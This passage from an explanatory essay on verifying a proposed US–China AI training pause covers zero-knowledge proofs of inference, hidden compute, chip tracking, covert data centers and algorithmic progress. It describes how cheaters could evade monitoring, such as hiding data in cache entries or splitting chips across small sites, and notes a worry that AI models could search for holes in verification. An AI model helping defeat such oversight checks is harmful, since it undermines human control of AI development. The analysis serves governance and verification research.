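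In an informal experiment on closing this gap, proving that a committed model had produced a single token, with the chip's exact arithmetic, took more than a million times as long as producing the token. The models and inputs were tiny, so the figure for a large model could be different. A version using whole-number arithmetic was about ten times faster to prove, but it let the prover hide roughly 0.3 bits in each token, perhaps a tenth of the information a token can carry.

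### Does sampling make the proofs affordable?

An overhead of a million would rule out proving everything, but the verifier needs proofs only for a random sample, as with replay. If the prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs, it can prove a share of

$$\frac{0.001}{10^{6}} = 10^{-9},$$

or one token in a billion. At OpenRouter's volume of two trillion tokens a day, that would be 2,000 proofs a day. By the sampling formula from the previous section, a prover with a billion false tokens would have a 63 percent chance of detection. At a few bytes per token, it could send out a few gigabytes before the verifier should expect to catch it.

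The researcher who made this estimate later found that it was too low. Each proof would cover one step of inference, which takes the KV cache and the latest token and produces a new token and new cache entries. A false step could hide data in the new entries as well as in the token. For Kimi K3, these entries come to about 30 kilobytes per token, roughly 10,000 times the size of the token, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes.

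Thirty terabytes is enough to leak a one-terabyte model many times over, but it would not support much training. If each compressed update is 27 gigabytes, as in the earlier estimate, about 1,100 racks could send one update each, while a long training run needs thousands of such exchanges. The larger figure also matters less if the cache never leaves the rack, because the false entries would then not cross a tap.

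Long prompts may be a more serious problem. A Plan A co-author reports that, according to experts on zero-knowledge proofs, the prover has to prove the computation for every token in the context, meaning all the text the model takes into account. If the context averages 10,000 tokens, the overhead rises from a factor of a million to a factor of ten billion. The same 0.1 percent of computing power would then be enough to check only one token in ten trillion. At OpenRouter's volume, that is one proof every five days, which is far too few to deter a cheater.

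The researcher behind the sampling estimate disputes this. The cache already contains the results for earlier tokens, so the prover could publish hashes of its entries as it goes and prove only the newest step. If an earlier entry was false, the verifier would have a chance of sampling the step that produced it. This seems right in principle, but each new step uses the whole cache, which at 10,000 tokens and 30 kilobytes per token comes to 300 megabytes. The proof would have to connect all that data to the published hashes, so long contexts would probably require some extra computation, though not 10,000 times as much. The co-author has also heard that solutions are on the way. Measuring this overhead on a large model with a long context would help settle the disagreement.

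Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper method for training, and something similar might work for inference. During the run, the prover commits to selected intermediate results. If the auditor challenges a step, the prover repeats it on ordinary AI chips and supplies the values in between. The proof then only has to show that these values match the commitments and that a random sample of the operations connecting them is correct. The researchers estimate that the method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a large training run, not counting the proofs, and that a working version would take about three years. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

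Their design would also keep the model's architecture private, which most existing systems don't do. ZKML and zkLLM hide the weights but reveal details such as the number of layers, because the equations in the proof follow the model's structure. Cankaya mentions a method that reveals only the model's approximate size, but it applies to an older type of model used mainly for images.

Software errors are another risk. If a programmer leaves out one of the equations that a proof should check, a prover may be able to produce valid proofs of false statements without anyone noticing. Researchers have found such errors in existing proof systems. Both governments would therefore have to examine the proof software at least as carefully as the inference programs on the whitelist.

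## How much computing power could stay hidden?

Interconnect limits, memory wipes and replay cannot stop a state from training a forbidden model on chips the verifier doesn't know about. The number of hidden chips also affects how strict the monitoring needs to be.

Plan A estimates that a US–China deal would leave about 1 percent or less of AI computing power hidden. Outsiders' estimates of China's chips are far less precise than that today, but a deal would give investigators records and access they now lack.

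### How strict do the checks need to be?

Suppose a state hides a share $h$ of its AI computing power, and the checks slow training on the rest by a factor of $S$. If it cheated on every chip it had, it could train at a fraction

$$h + \frac{1-h}{S}$$

of its full speed. The table gives the result for two hidden shares.

| Slowdown on monitored chips | Training speed with 0.1% hidden | Training speed with 1.5% hidden |
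|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.51% |

If 0.1 percent of computing power is hidden, hidden and monitored chips contribute equally to cheating when checks slow cheating on the monitored chips by a factor of about 1,000. Making the checks ten times stricter would cut the cheater's total only from 0.2 to 0.11 percent. If 1.5 percent is hidden, the two contributions are equal at a slowdown of about 66, and even perfect checks would leave the cheater with 1.5 percent.

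Strong checks on monitored chips still matter even if other chips are hidden. By the earlier estimate, a 10 MB/s cap might slow only about tenfold a cheater that compressed its updates and exchanged them rarely. The monitored chips would then be a bigger danger than the hidden ones in both columns.

The formula overstates what a cheater could gain from monitored chips, since using them all for training would cut off its customers and risk detection. But even a small share can be a lot of computing power. A Plan A co-author puts the scenario's world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 0.1 percent of that is 200,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to infer China's computing power from its workloads, estimates that 128,000 would cover all of the country's current model training and research.

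### What do 98.5 percent and 0.1 percent refer to?

The figures for Plan A look inconsistent partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 99% | AI computing power in large data centers that owners could declare |
| 98.5% | Existing chips that investigators could trace |
| At most about 1% | What each country thinks the other might be hiding at the end of 2029 |
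| 0.25% | A covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, as a share of the world total |
| 0.1% | Unmonitored share at the optimistic end of an 80 percent interval |

The first figure, from a summary of Plan A by Rodriguez and Cox, describes where chips normally are, before anyone tries to hide them. The second comes from Astral Codex Ten. The 1.5 percent that investigators fail to trace would include chips that owners had scrapped or lost, so not all of it would be available to a covert project. But to be cautious, Alexander assumes that China has hidden the whole 1.5 percent and is using it to train military AI.

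He also changes the denominator, applying 98.5 percent first to all existing chips and later to China's. This may explain the fourth figure, which comes from the same co-author. If 500,000 H100-equivalents were 1.5 percent of China's chips, China would have about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total. That seems plausible, so the two figures could describe the same project, though the writers may not have derived them this way. The formula above should use the cheating state's own total as the denominator. In this example, the checks would therefore need to slow training by a factor of about 66, rather than the factor of about 400 that results from using the world total.

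The 0.1 percent figure is a best case. An 80 percent interval usually leaves a 10 percent chance on each side, so the true share would be 0.1 percent or lower only about one time in ten. Engineers are therefore unlikely to need a stricter target than thousandfold, and they would need that one only if the investigators did very well.

### Can investigators trace the chips that already exist?

Most AI chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Plan A would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have passed it on.

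Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how often this happens. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, and more than the whole covert project in Plan A. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's supply, but its total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (cited in Mint, *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted NVIDIA chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

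Estimates of China's total are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on workloads gives nearly the same number, and the two analysts didn't compare notes until they had finished. Both estimates are very uncertain, though, so their agreement is limited evidence that the number is right. The workload estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 chips and assumes that only 20 percent of the country's chips are running at a time. Its analyst considers anything from 10 to 30 percent reasonable, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The first analyst is confident in the answer only to within a factor of ten.

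Under Plan A's standard, investigators could lose track of at most 42,000 out of a stock of 2.8 million. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 30 times that number.

A deal would make smuggled chips much easier to find, because the smugglers and their customers would no longer have the same reasons to hide them. A Chinese company that bought restricted chips conceals them from the US government, but it knows where they are, and under Plan A it could declare them without punishment. However, the Chinese government would also learn where they were, and might order some owners not to declare them. American records would not help find chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, so the US would depend on sales records from China, the country it suspected of hiding chips.

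Paper trails can fill some of the gaps. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to identify likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other Chinese documents, and found projects worth over $3 billion that were designed around restricted NVIDIA chips (*Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, The Business Times). But some of these projects were only plans, and Reuters could not establish whether the chips had arrived at a site in Gansu province. These buyers had also left their plans in documents that outsiders could obtain, which a state preparing a covert project would presumably avoid doing.

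### Can a state hide newly made chips?

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The few other companies that can make AI chips include Intel and China's SMIC. Under Plan A, chip factories and their customers would register with their governments and admit inspectors, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this system to American rules for addictive medicines and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent.

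In the scenario, the world's total computing power seems to grow by about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2029. If factories wrote off half a percent of that as defective and secretly shipped it, they would divert 400,000 H100-equivalents in a year, nearly enough for the covert project. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the testing and destruction of faulty chips as well as outgoing shipments.

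Governments and companies have begun to build parts of such a system for export control. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 16, 2026, that requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Data centers must answer questions about their customers. Exporters who ship to American-owned buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, can avoid a separate license by reporting the shipments monthly. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule consistently.

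Two weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. Mint didn't report how this works, but in one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Nobody has to visit the chip, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

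A thief can also disconnect the chip from the internet. Whoever runs the tracking system would know that the chip had stopped reporting, but not whether it had broken or been moved to a secret site. Tracking would be most useful for prompting inspections, in which the registered owner would have to produce the chip or its remains.

If the controls on new production hold, a covert project has to rely on the chips it hid at the start. These gradually fail, and they become a smaller share of the total as the world builds more. A tenfold increase in the world's computing power would cut the hidden 500,000 from 0.25 to 0.025 percent of the total. But the same growth gives a cheater more monitored chips to misuse. By the formula above, the slowdown at which the monitored chips match the hidden ones would rise from 400 to about 4,000, so the limits on data transfer might have to become stricter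 over time.

### How could a rival find an undeclared data center?

Electricity use is an obvious clue to a large site. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, and the server and cooling roughly double that, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, close to the output of a large power plant. Chips in 2029 will do more work per watt, but even with a fivefold improvement, the same computing power would need 140 megawatts. A utility would almost certainly notice this demand, but in a covert state project the utility might help keep the secret, and a rival would have to detect the demand from outside. The site could make that harder by using its own generators or sharing a power supply with a metal smelter. No public test has shown how well power data would work against a government trying to mislead observers.

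Satellite images can reveal construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but they work best for the largest sites, which a cheater would avoid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public sources, and estimates that it includes only 10 to 20 percent of those that exist. Intelligence agencies can certainly see more than that, but how much more is secret. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's help, which suggests it considers their present methods inadequate.

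**Inspections** give much stronger evidence once inspectors are inside, since AI chips are easy to recognize. But inspectors need to know which building to enter, and the host has to let them in before the operator can move the chips. For undeclared sites, inspections therefore mostly confirm or rule out suspicions from other sources.

**Whistleblowers** could supply the address. The United Nations brief includes protection for whistleblowers among the methods of verification, and Plan A adds money and amnesty. If each of 500 employees had a 0.1 percent chance per year of exposing the project, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be

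$$1 - 0.999^{500 \times 10} \approx 99\%.$$

With a 0.01 percent chance per employee, it falls to 39 percent. Nobody knows the right number for a secret military project, where the state has chosen the staff for loyalty and their families live within its reach.

The smuggling cases give some idea of how much human sources and documents can reveal. Epoch AI used indictments and investigative reporting to account for nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, a little under half of its median estimate of the total. That is impressive for work without inspection rights, but it is far below the 98.5 percent that Plan A needs, and the evidence often emerged well after the chips had moved.

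A finished model may also contain evidence of the chips used to make it. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* describes research by Unemployment Labs, which found patterns in the weights of six Chinese models that matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. However, it identifies the chips that generated the initial random weights, which may not be the ones used for training, and it doesn't show where the chips were. It also requires access to the weights, which a covert project would keep secret.

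### Many small sites

A state could also divide its hidden chips among many ordinary-looking buildings. In the scenario, companies have to declare their chips once they own more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could stay below that threshold by splitting them among about 180 sites with separate owners. At the H100's efficiency, each site would use around 4 megawatts, about as much as a few thousand homes, and satellites would probably not distinguish it from other small data centers and factories.

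The sites would then have to train together over long distances, using the methods that require infrequent communication. They would have a large advantage over monitored racks because nobody would cap their connections. Sending the 27-gigabyte compressed update from the earlier estimate takes about 45 minutes at 10 MB/s, but 22 seconds over a 10-gigabit line. If each site had to receive the other 179 updates separately, each exchange would still take about an hour. Faster lines, a better way to combine updates, or fewer and larger sites would help.

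This possibility is one reason to concentrate on tracking chips, since a search for large buildings would miss such a project. But dividing the chips requires 180 power connections, many more technicians, and a cover story for each owner, any of which could give the project away. It is hard to say whether small sites are safer for the cheater than one well-guarded bunker, and the answer may depend on the country.

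### How fast could a covert project advance?

Plan A allows for some computing power staying hidden, and relies on covert projects being slow. The model behind this assumes that a state has the chips it diverted before the deal took hold and can get few others. It estimates how much longer an intelligence explosion (AI research that AIs themselves keep accelerating) would take with so little computing power. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

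If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of a leading developer's computing power would be $6 \times 6 = 36$ times slower. An explosion that took the leader one year would take the covert project 36 years, or between 12 and 64 years if the ends of the interval are also squared. This rough extrapolation fits the writers' claim that a covert project would need more than a decade, but it depends heavily on the ratio, which nobody has measured. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

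The calculation assumes that the covert project works alone, but it might take two shortcuts that a count of hidden chips wouldn't reveal. It might steal the weights of a more advanced model and start from there. In the scenario, the Consortium becomes confident by January 2030 that its members can prevent such theft. Larsen says the date isn't essential, since the parties could extend the pause, but they eventually have to agree on whether theft is preventable. The project might also question a permitted model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Larsen wants better estimates of how much a project could gain this way.

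Larsen also reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. By 2040 the scenario's governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have better technology, including lie detectors and AI verification that protects privacy. One co-author thinks governments would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without that technology, but is less sure of this.

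One argument is that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else keeps building, but could give their owner a serious advantage if the world stopped making AI chips altogether and dismantled its chip industry. A commenter replied that the covert project would then be unable to replace its chips. Even if it built a smarter AI, it would probably need robots, factories and more chips to gain power over other countries, and these would be very conspicuous in a world without them. This reply is persuasive for the first few years, but after that its strength depends on how much more the same chips could do as algorithms improved.

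## Would stopping training stop dangerous progress?

A verified halt to training would slow dangerous progress but not stop it. Chips that run only inference can still produce data for training on hidden chips and run AI models that do AI research. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms, which would let a hidden project do more with the chips it has. People could also misuse existing models, or get better results from them, without changing any weights. How much this matters depends largely on how capable the permitted models are when the halt begins and how long the halt lasts.

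### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate and grade rollouts, so it needs less communication than ordinary training. The informal analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on communication alone may therefore slow reinforcement learning very little.

The author proposes three stronger measures and thinks any one of them would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

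- The verifier accounts for more than 95 percent of the data center's computation or memory. It replays a sample of the recorded inference, measures how much computing time or memory the work took, and compares the total with what the chips could have provided.
- The operator wipes each rack's memory every few minutes.
- Replay becomes so precise that a prover could hide data in less than 0.01 percent of a rack's output. Current prototypes leave room for about 1 percent.

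Frequent wipes look the least practical, since even Amodo Design's faster method would take an estimated 43 minutes per wipe. More precise replay looks better, because exact replay would in principle leave almost no room for hidden data, though so far it exists only in small tests.

Accounting for nearly all computation is hard because some chips are idle at night. The operator could switch those chips off or fill their memory with data that the verifier chooses, as in a memory wipe. The 95 percent figure assumes that a state might hide about 5 percent of its computing power. With Plan A's figure of about 1 percent, the verifier would have to account for about 99 percent of the computation, and small measurement errors would start to matter.

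The author guesses that these measures would delay a cheater by at least a year, because developing algorithms to get around them would take that long, if it is possible at all. By then, governments might have worked on verification for about two years and might be able to build sturdier security features into the chips. This is one person's judgment after about a week of research. The author at first called it an open question whether anyone could build such checks quickly, then added a note that it seemed feasible and that some prototypes would probably appear within months.

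The estimate also assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up AI research. If powerful AI could quickly invent new training algorithms, the author sees no fundamental reason why limits on communication would still slow progress. In the scenario, the pause begins in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research, so Plan A would depend on these checks in roughly the conditions where the author trusts them least.

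### Permitted models can do AI research

A model can read papers, propose experiments, write code and analyze results without any change to its weights. All of this is inference, so a permitted model could do it on monitored chips and pass every check for training.

AI companies report that their models already do a lot of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic compiled these figures itself and used its own models for the ratings.

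Even at face value, the index says little about speed. Suppose Anthropic's staff led as much research as before and Claude's share came on top. The total would then be

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as large, or about 35 percent more research. That would be a substantial gain, but far from an intelligence explosion. It could also be an overestimate if Claude mostly leads the easier projects.

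Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an independent test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but think it is less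 clear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities.

An inference-only rule would also prevent researchers, whether human or AI, from running large training experiments on monitored chips. To find out if a new training method works, somebody has to train a model with it. A thousand AI researchers with excellent ideas would have to test them on hidden chips, or on models small enough to train inside one rack. This seems like a strong reason to expect progress to slow during a pause, but not to stop. Permitted models could still work on chip design, faster inference software and mathematical theory, and could build up a stock of untested ideas for whoever resumed training first.

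In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, worries that a government that wanted to cheat might have millions of AIs as capable as human experts to search for holes in the verification system. He proposes that AI models worldwide should have guardrails that stop them from helping with such a search, but concedes that this is tricky, since anyone who wants to strengthen the checks has to study their weaknesses too.

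The parties could reduce these dangers by permitting only weaker models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by MIRI researchers that would halt large training runs and let existing models keep running. The researchers wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. If Anthropic's index is even roughly right, that was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now. They also say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. By 2029, the parties might therefore have to take the best models off the whitelist and return to older ones. This would upset customers and reduce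 companies' revenue, removing part of the appeal of an inference-only pause.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of chips one-third as large every year. If a rule starts by covering clusters of $N_0$ chips and the annual gain is $g$, then after $t$ years it has to cover clusters of

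$$N_t = \frac{N_0}{g^t}.$$

In the first year of Plan A's deal, companies have to declare their chips once they own more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Five years later, the equivalent threshold would be

$$\frac{2{,}800}{3^5} = \frac{2{,}800}{243} \approx 12.$$

A dozen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost less than $500,000 at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their draft treaty starts with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, close to the result of this calculation.

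After five years, twelve chips could train whatever 2,800 chips could train at the start, which might not include a dangerous AI. But any safety margin in the original threshold would have shrunk by a factor of 243.

Some progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning.

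There are good reasons to doubt that algorithms would keep improving this fast during a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, so slower growth in computing power slows algorithmic progress too. This fits the point about experiments. However, the paper also assumes that a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI software ever faster without more chips, will not happen, and this is one of the main dangers a pause is meant to prevent.

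Many improvements may also be useless to a small project. A commenter on Plan A claims that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If most of the gain does appear only in large training runs, a project with twelve chips would gain far less than a factor of 243. A commenter on *introduction for and reactions to plan a* says that sudden design breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more likely.

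If algorithms took two years to improve as much as they now do in one, the threshold would fall to about 180 chips after five years, rather than 12. Inspectors would still have to find sites about one-sixteenth the size of those they started with. A short pause could work at either rate, but a pause of ten years or more would require some way to slow the research itself.

### Should AI researchers be free to publish?

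Plan A aims to slow algorithmic research by making all of it public. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* calls this the plan's "beating heart", because governments and outside experts can only decide what to restrict if they can see what researchers are doing.

Publication could slow research because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries it must share with its competitors. One of the plan's authors called this "a feature, not a bug" in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post. The group would rather see AI improve through bigger training runs than through better algorithms. It accepts that some algorithmic progress will continue, and thinks that solving alignment probably requires it.

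A critic in the same discussion wanted almost the opposite. He proposed limiting advanced AI research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American labs and American ones in Chinese labs. The United States has restricted what experts can publish about military radar since the Second World War, and has controlled knowledge of nuclear weapons even more strictly. If researchers can publish freely, he argued, somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and rules about giant data centers will then be of little use. He thought most advances in AI came from people giving their discoveries away, and his main example was the paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic later built on.

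A Plan A author replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' arguments that their systems are safe. He also objected to restricting speech in general, but was open to a stricter version if there was enough political will and the parties could reduce the harm.

Another commenter raised a problem with secrecy between two governments. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's labs and learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it on chips hidden from the other. The critic answered that this would still be better than giving the algorithm to everyone, but that it would be very bad news and would probably lead to human extinction within three years. He wanted secrecy in order to delay the discovery.

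The critic seems right that secrecy would slow research more than openness. Publication gives every covert project the results of the world's research, and it might discourage research less than intended. A participant in the discussion described a podcast in which Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, accepted a version of the second point. Researchers like to publish, so a rule that lets them do so at well-funded companies could attract talent. According to this account, Dean said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because transparency alone could not be relied on to slow research enough.

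Regulators may struggle with that task. Another commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its AI more pleasant to use but leaves out important details. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 employees has investigated, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and presidents are occupied with other disputes. He doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, which is the slower rate in the example above. He was much more confident that governments could control chips and chip factories.

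Openness creates another problem that is hard to avoid. Anyone can download the weights of many existing models, and a newly published technique might make those models dangerous. No verifier can recall files that people have already copied. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models above its proposed limit by mid-2025, and many of these are openly available. The treaty wouldn't try to stop people from using these models, but it would forbid anyone to train them much further.

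Davidson's main objection concerns what happens to all the unused ideas. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and the Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could put every banned technique to work almost at once. It would also have far more chips, since the world keeps building data centers during the slowdown. By Forethought's reading of the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would otherwise have taken a year would take about

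$$\frac{365}{5^2} \approx 15 \text{ days}$$

in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. These numbers assume that the same ratio holds across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, which nobody can know. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and Davidson says the plan's authors are well aware of the problem.

He suggests starting the other way around, by freezing the construction of chips and data centers and letting software improve slowly. Larsen agrees that a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on algorithms. The drawback is that better software, unlike a data center, can leak to covert projects. Davidson is unsure which is safer, but leans toward limiting hardware first, because governments could easily build more data centers later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

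A limit on new chips would also reduce the danger if a government abandoned an agreement that relied on inference-only verification. A data center restricted to inference still contains chips that can train models, and the government could begin to reconnect them. If it had fewer of these chips, it could do less with them before others responded.

### Watching what people do with existing models

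People can get more out of a frozen model by letting it work longer on a problem, running many copies and keeping the best answer, or connecting it to better tools for searching, programming and checking its own work. These methods don't change the weights, and much of the software involved can run on ordinary computers outside the monitored racks, so the whitelist would restrict only part of that software.

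The supply of inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that rate of growth in agent capacity continued through a two-year pause, the world could run about 21 times as many agents at the end as at the beginning, without anyone training a new model. The real figure would probably be lower, since some of the recent growth may have come from newer models that need less computing power to run.

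Some of those agents could do harm. Fist and colleagues describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If training stopped, criminals and hostile states could still use the existing capabilities of the permitted models. But those capabilities would probably improve more slowly, and defenders would have time to study a fixed set of models and repair the weaknesses those models can find. Existing misuse is therefore a weak argument against a pause, though it is a reason not to start one too late.

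Even people who want very strict rules tend to accept inference from today's models. The critic who wanted to restrict publication would also ban all new models, but he thought widely used existing ones probably wouldn't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combined them. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. People would have much longer to adapt to that change, though.

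Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous work, such as forbidden research toward superintelligence. They say it is "unclear" how difficult monitoring inference would be. AI companies already screen requests for signs that a user wants to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know whether this screening is comprehensive, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved. They warn that if AI advances far enough before an agreement begins, it might become impossible to verify that chips are used only for permitted purposes.

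A request to speed up numerical code might come from a weather service or a secret AI project, and the code could look the same. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests serve forbidden research, and an automated screen flags half of those but also 1 percent of innocent requests. The screen would then flag about 20 innocent requests for every violation it caught. Rerunning the AI's computation would not reveal why someone had made the request.

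The alternative is to monitor researchers rather than requests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This might be manageable for the leading companies, which the group estimates employ around 5,000 technical staff in total. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The method also becomes less reliable as AI does more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people and so be harder to notice.

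## How close is the technology to use?

A verified pause needs equipment that works on the day training stops. Most of the equipment for inference-only verification is still in the laboratory, and forecasts of when it could be ready range from one year to several. The forecasts differ partly because "ready" can mean a working device or a system that withstands a hostile government, or something in between.

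### From the laboratory to a hostile state

A check can be at one of three stages:

- **Laboratory prototype:** it works on machines that the researchers control, usually only a few.
- **Pilot:** it works in a data center with real users, without disrupting the service too much.
- **Adversarial use:** it works even when a government tries to defeat it with skilled engineers, spies and altered hardware.

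No check has reached adversarial use, and most are still laboratory prototypes.

| Check | Existing work | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data transfer | A traffic monitor on four rented chips and a cap on a single tray | Laboratory |
| Memory wipes | A wipe of a Raspberry Pi and speed measurements on a server | Laboratory |
| Network taps | Speed tests of traffic hashing | Laboratory |
| Replay | Experiments on small models, and a system for one rack under construction | Between laboratory and pilot |
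| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights | Laboratory |
| Shielding against leaks | A design with a list of parts | On paper |

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* is typical of the laboratory work. It compares hashing speed on a server's main processor and on a network card with its own processor, and it is written as a lab notebook so that other engineers can comment quickly. Cankaya's method for exact replay won a best-paper award at a 2026 machine learning workshop, which is a good sign for the idea but not a test of it against an attacker.

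Amodo Design is also building what it calls a pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, the replay method that tolerates small rounding differences, on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Most of the proposed limits apply to racks, so success would be much stronger evidence that the system works than success on one or two chips. It wouldn't show how well the system works across thousands of racks, or when the operator wants it to fail.

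Lucid Computing has started to work on the problem of hostile operators. It has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team (people whose job is to attack the system) tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures that a company selling the equipment might prefer not to disclose. But even a good red team is a weak substitute for a state, which could spend far more and might tamper with chips before they left the factory.

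Governments could get stronger evidence by testing each other's equipment. Amodo Design mentions a precedent from nuclear arms control, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers might attack each other's devices in one data center in each country. They could do this before any deal on training, using public models to avoid putting secrets at risk.

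### How long would it take?

Astral Codex Ten gives the shortest forecast, one to two years for the equipment in Plan A's verification supplement. The forecast assumes that auditors can enter a rival's data centers, which they can't do today. It also seems to assume steady funding, and Scott Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organizations developing the technology.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is more cautious. It concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The report covers both the development and the use of AI, a wider task than checking for training, and it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. It assumes no speculative advances in verification technology, but one of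 its schemes requires special-purpose hardware that would have to be designed, manufactured and installed in data centers.

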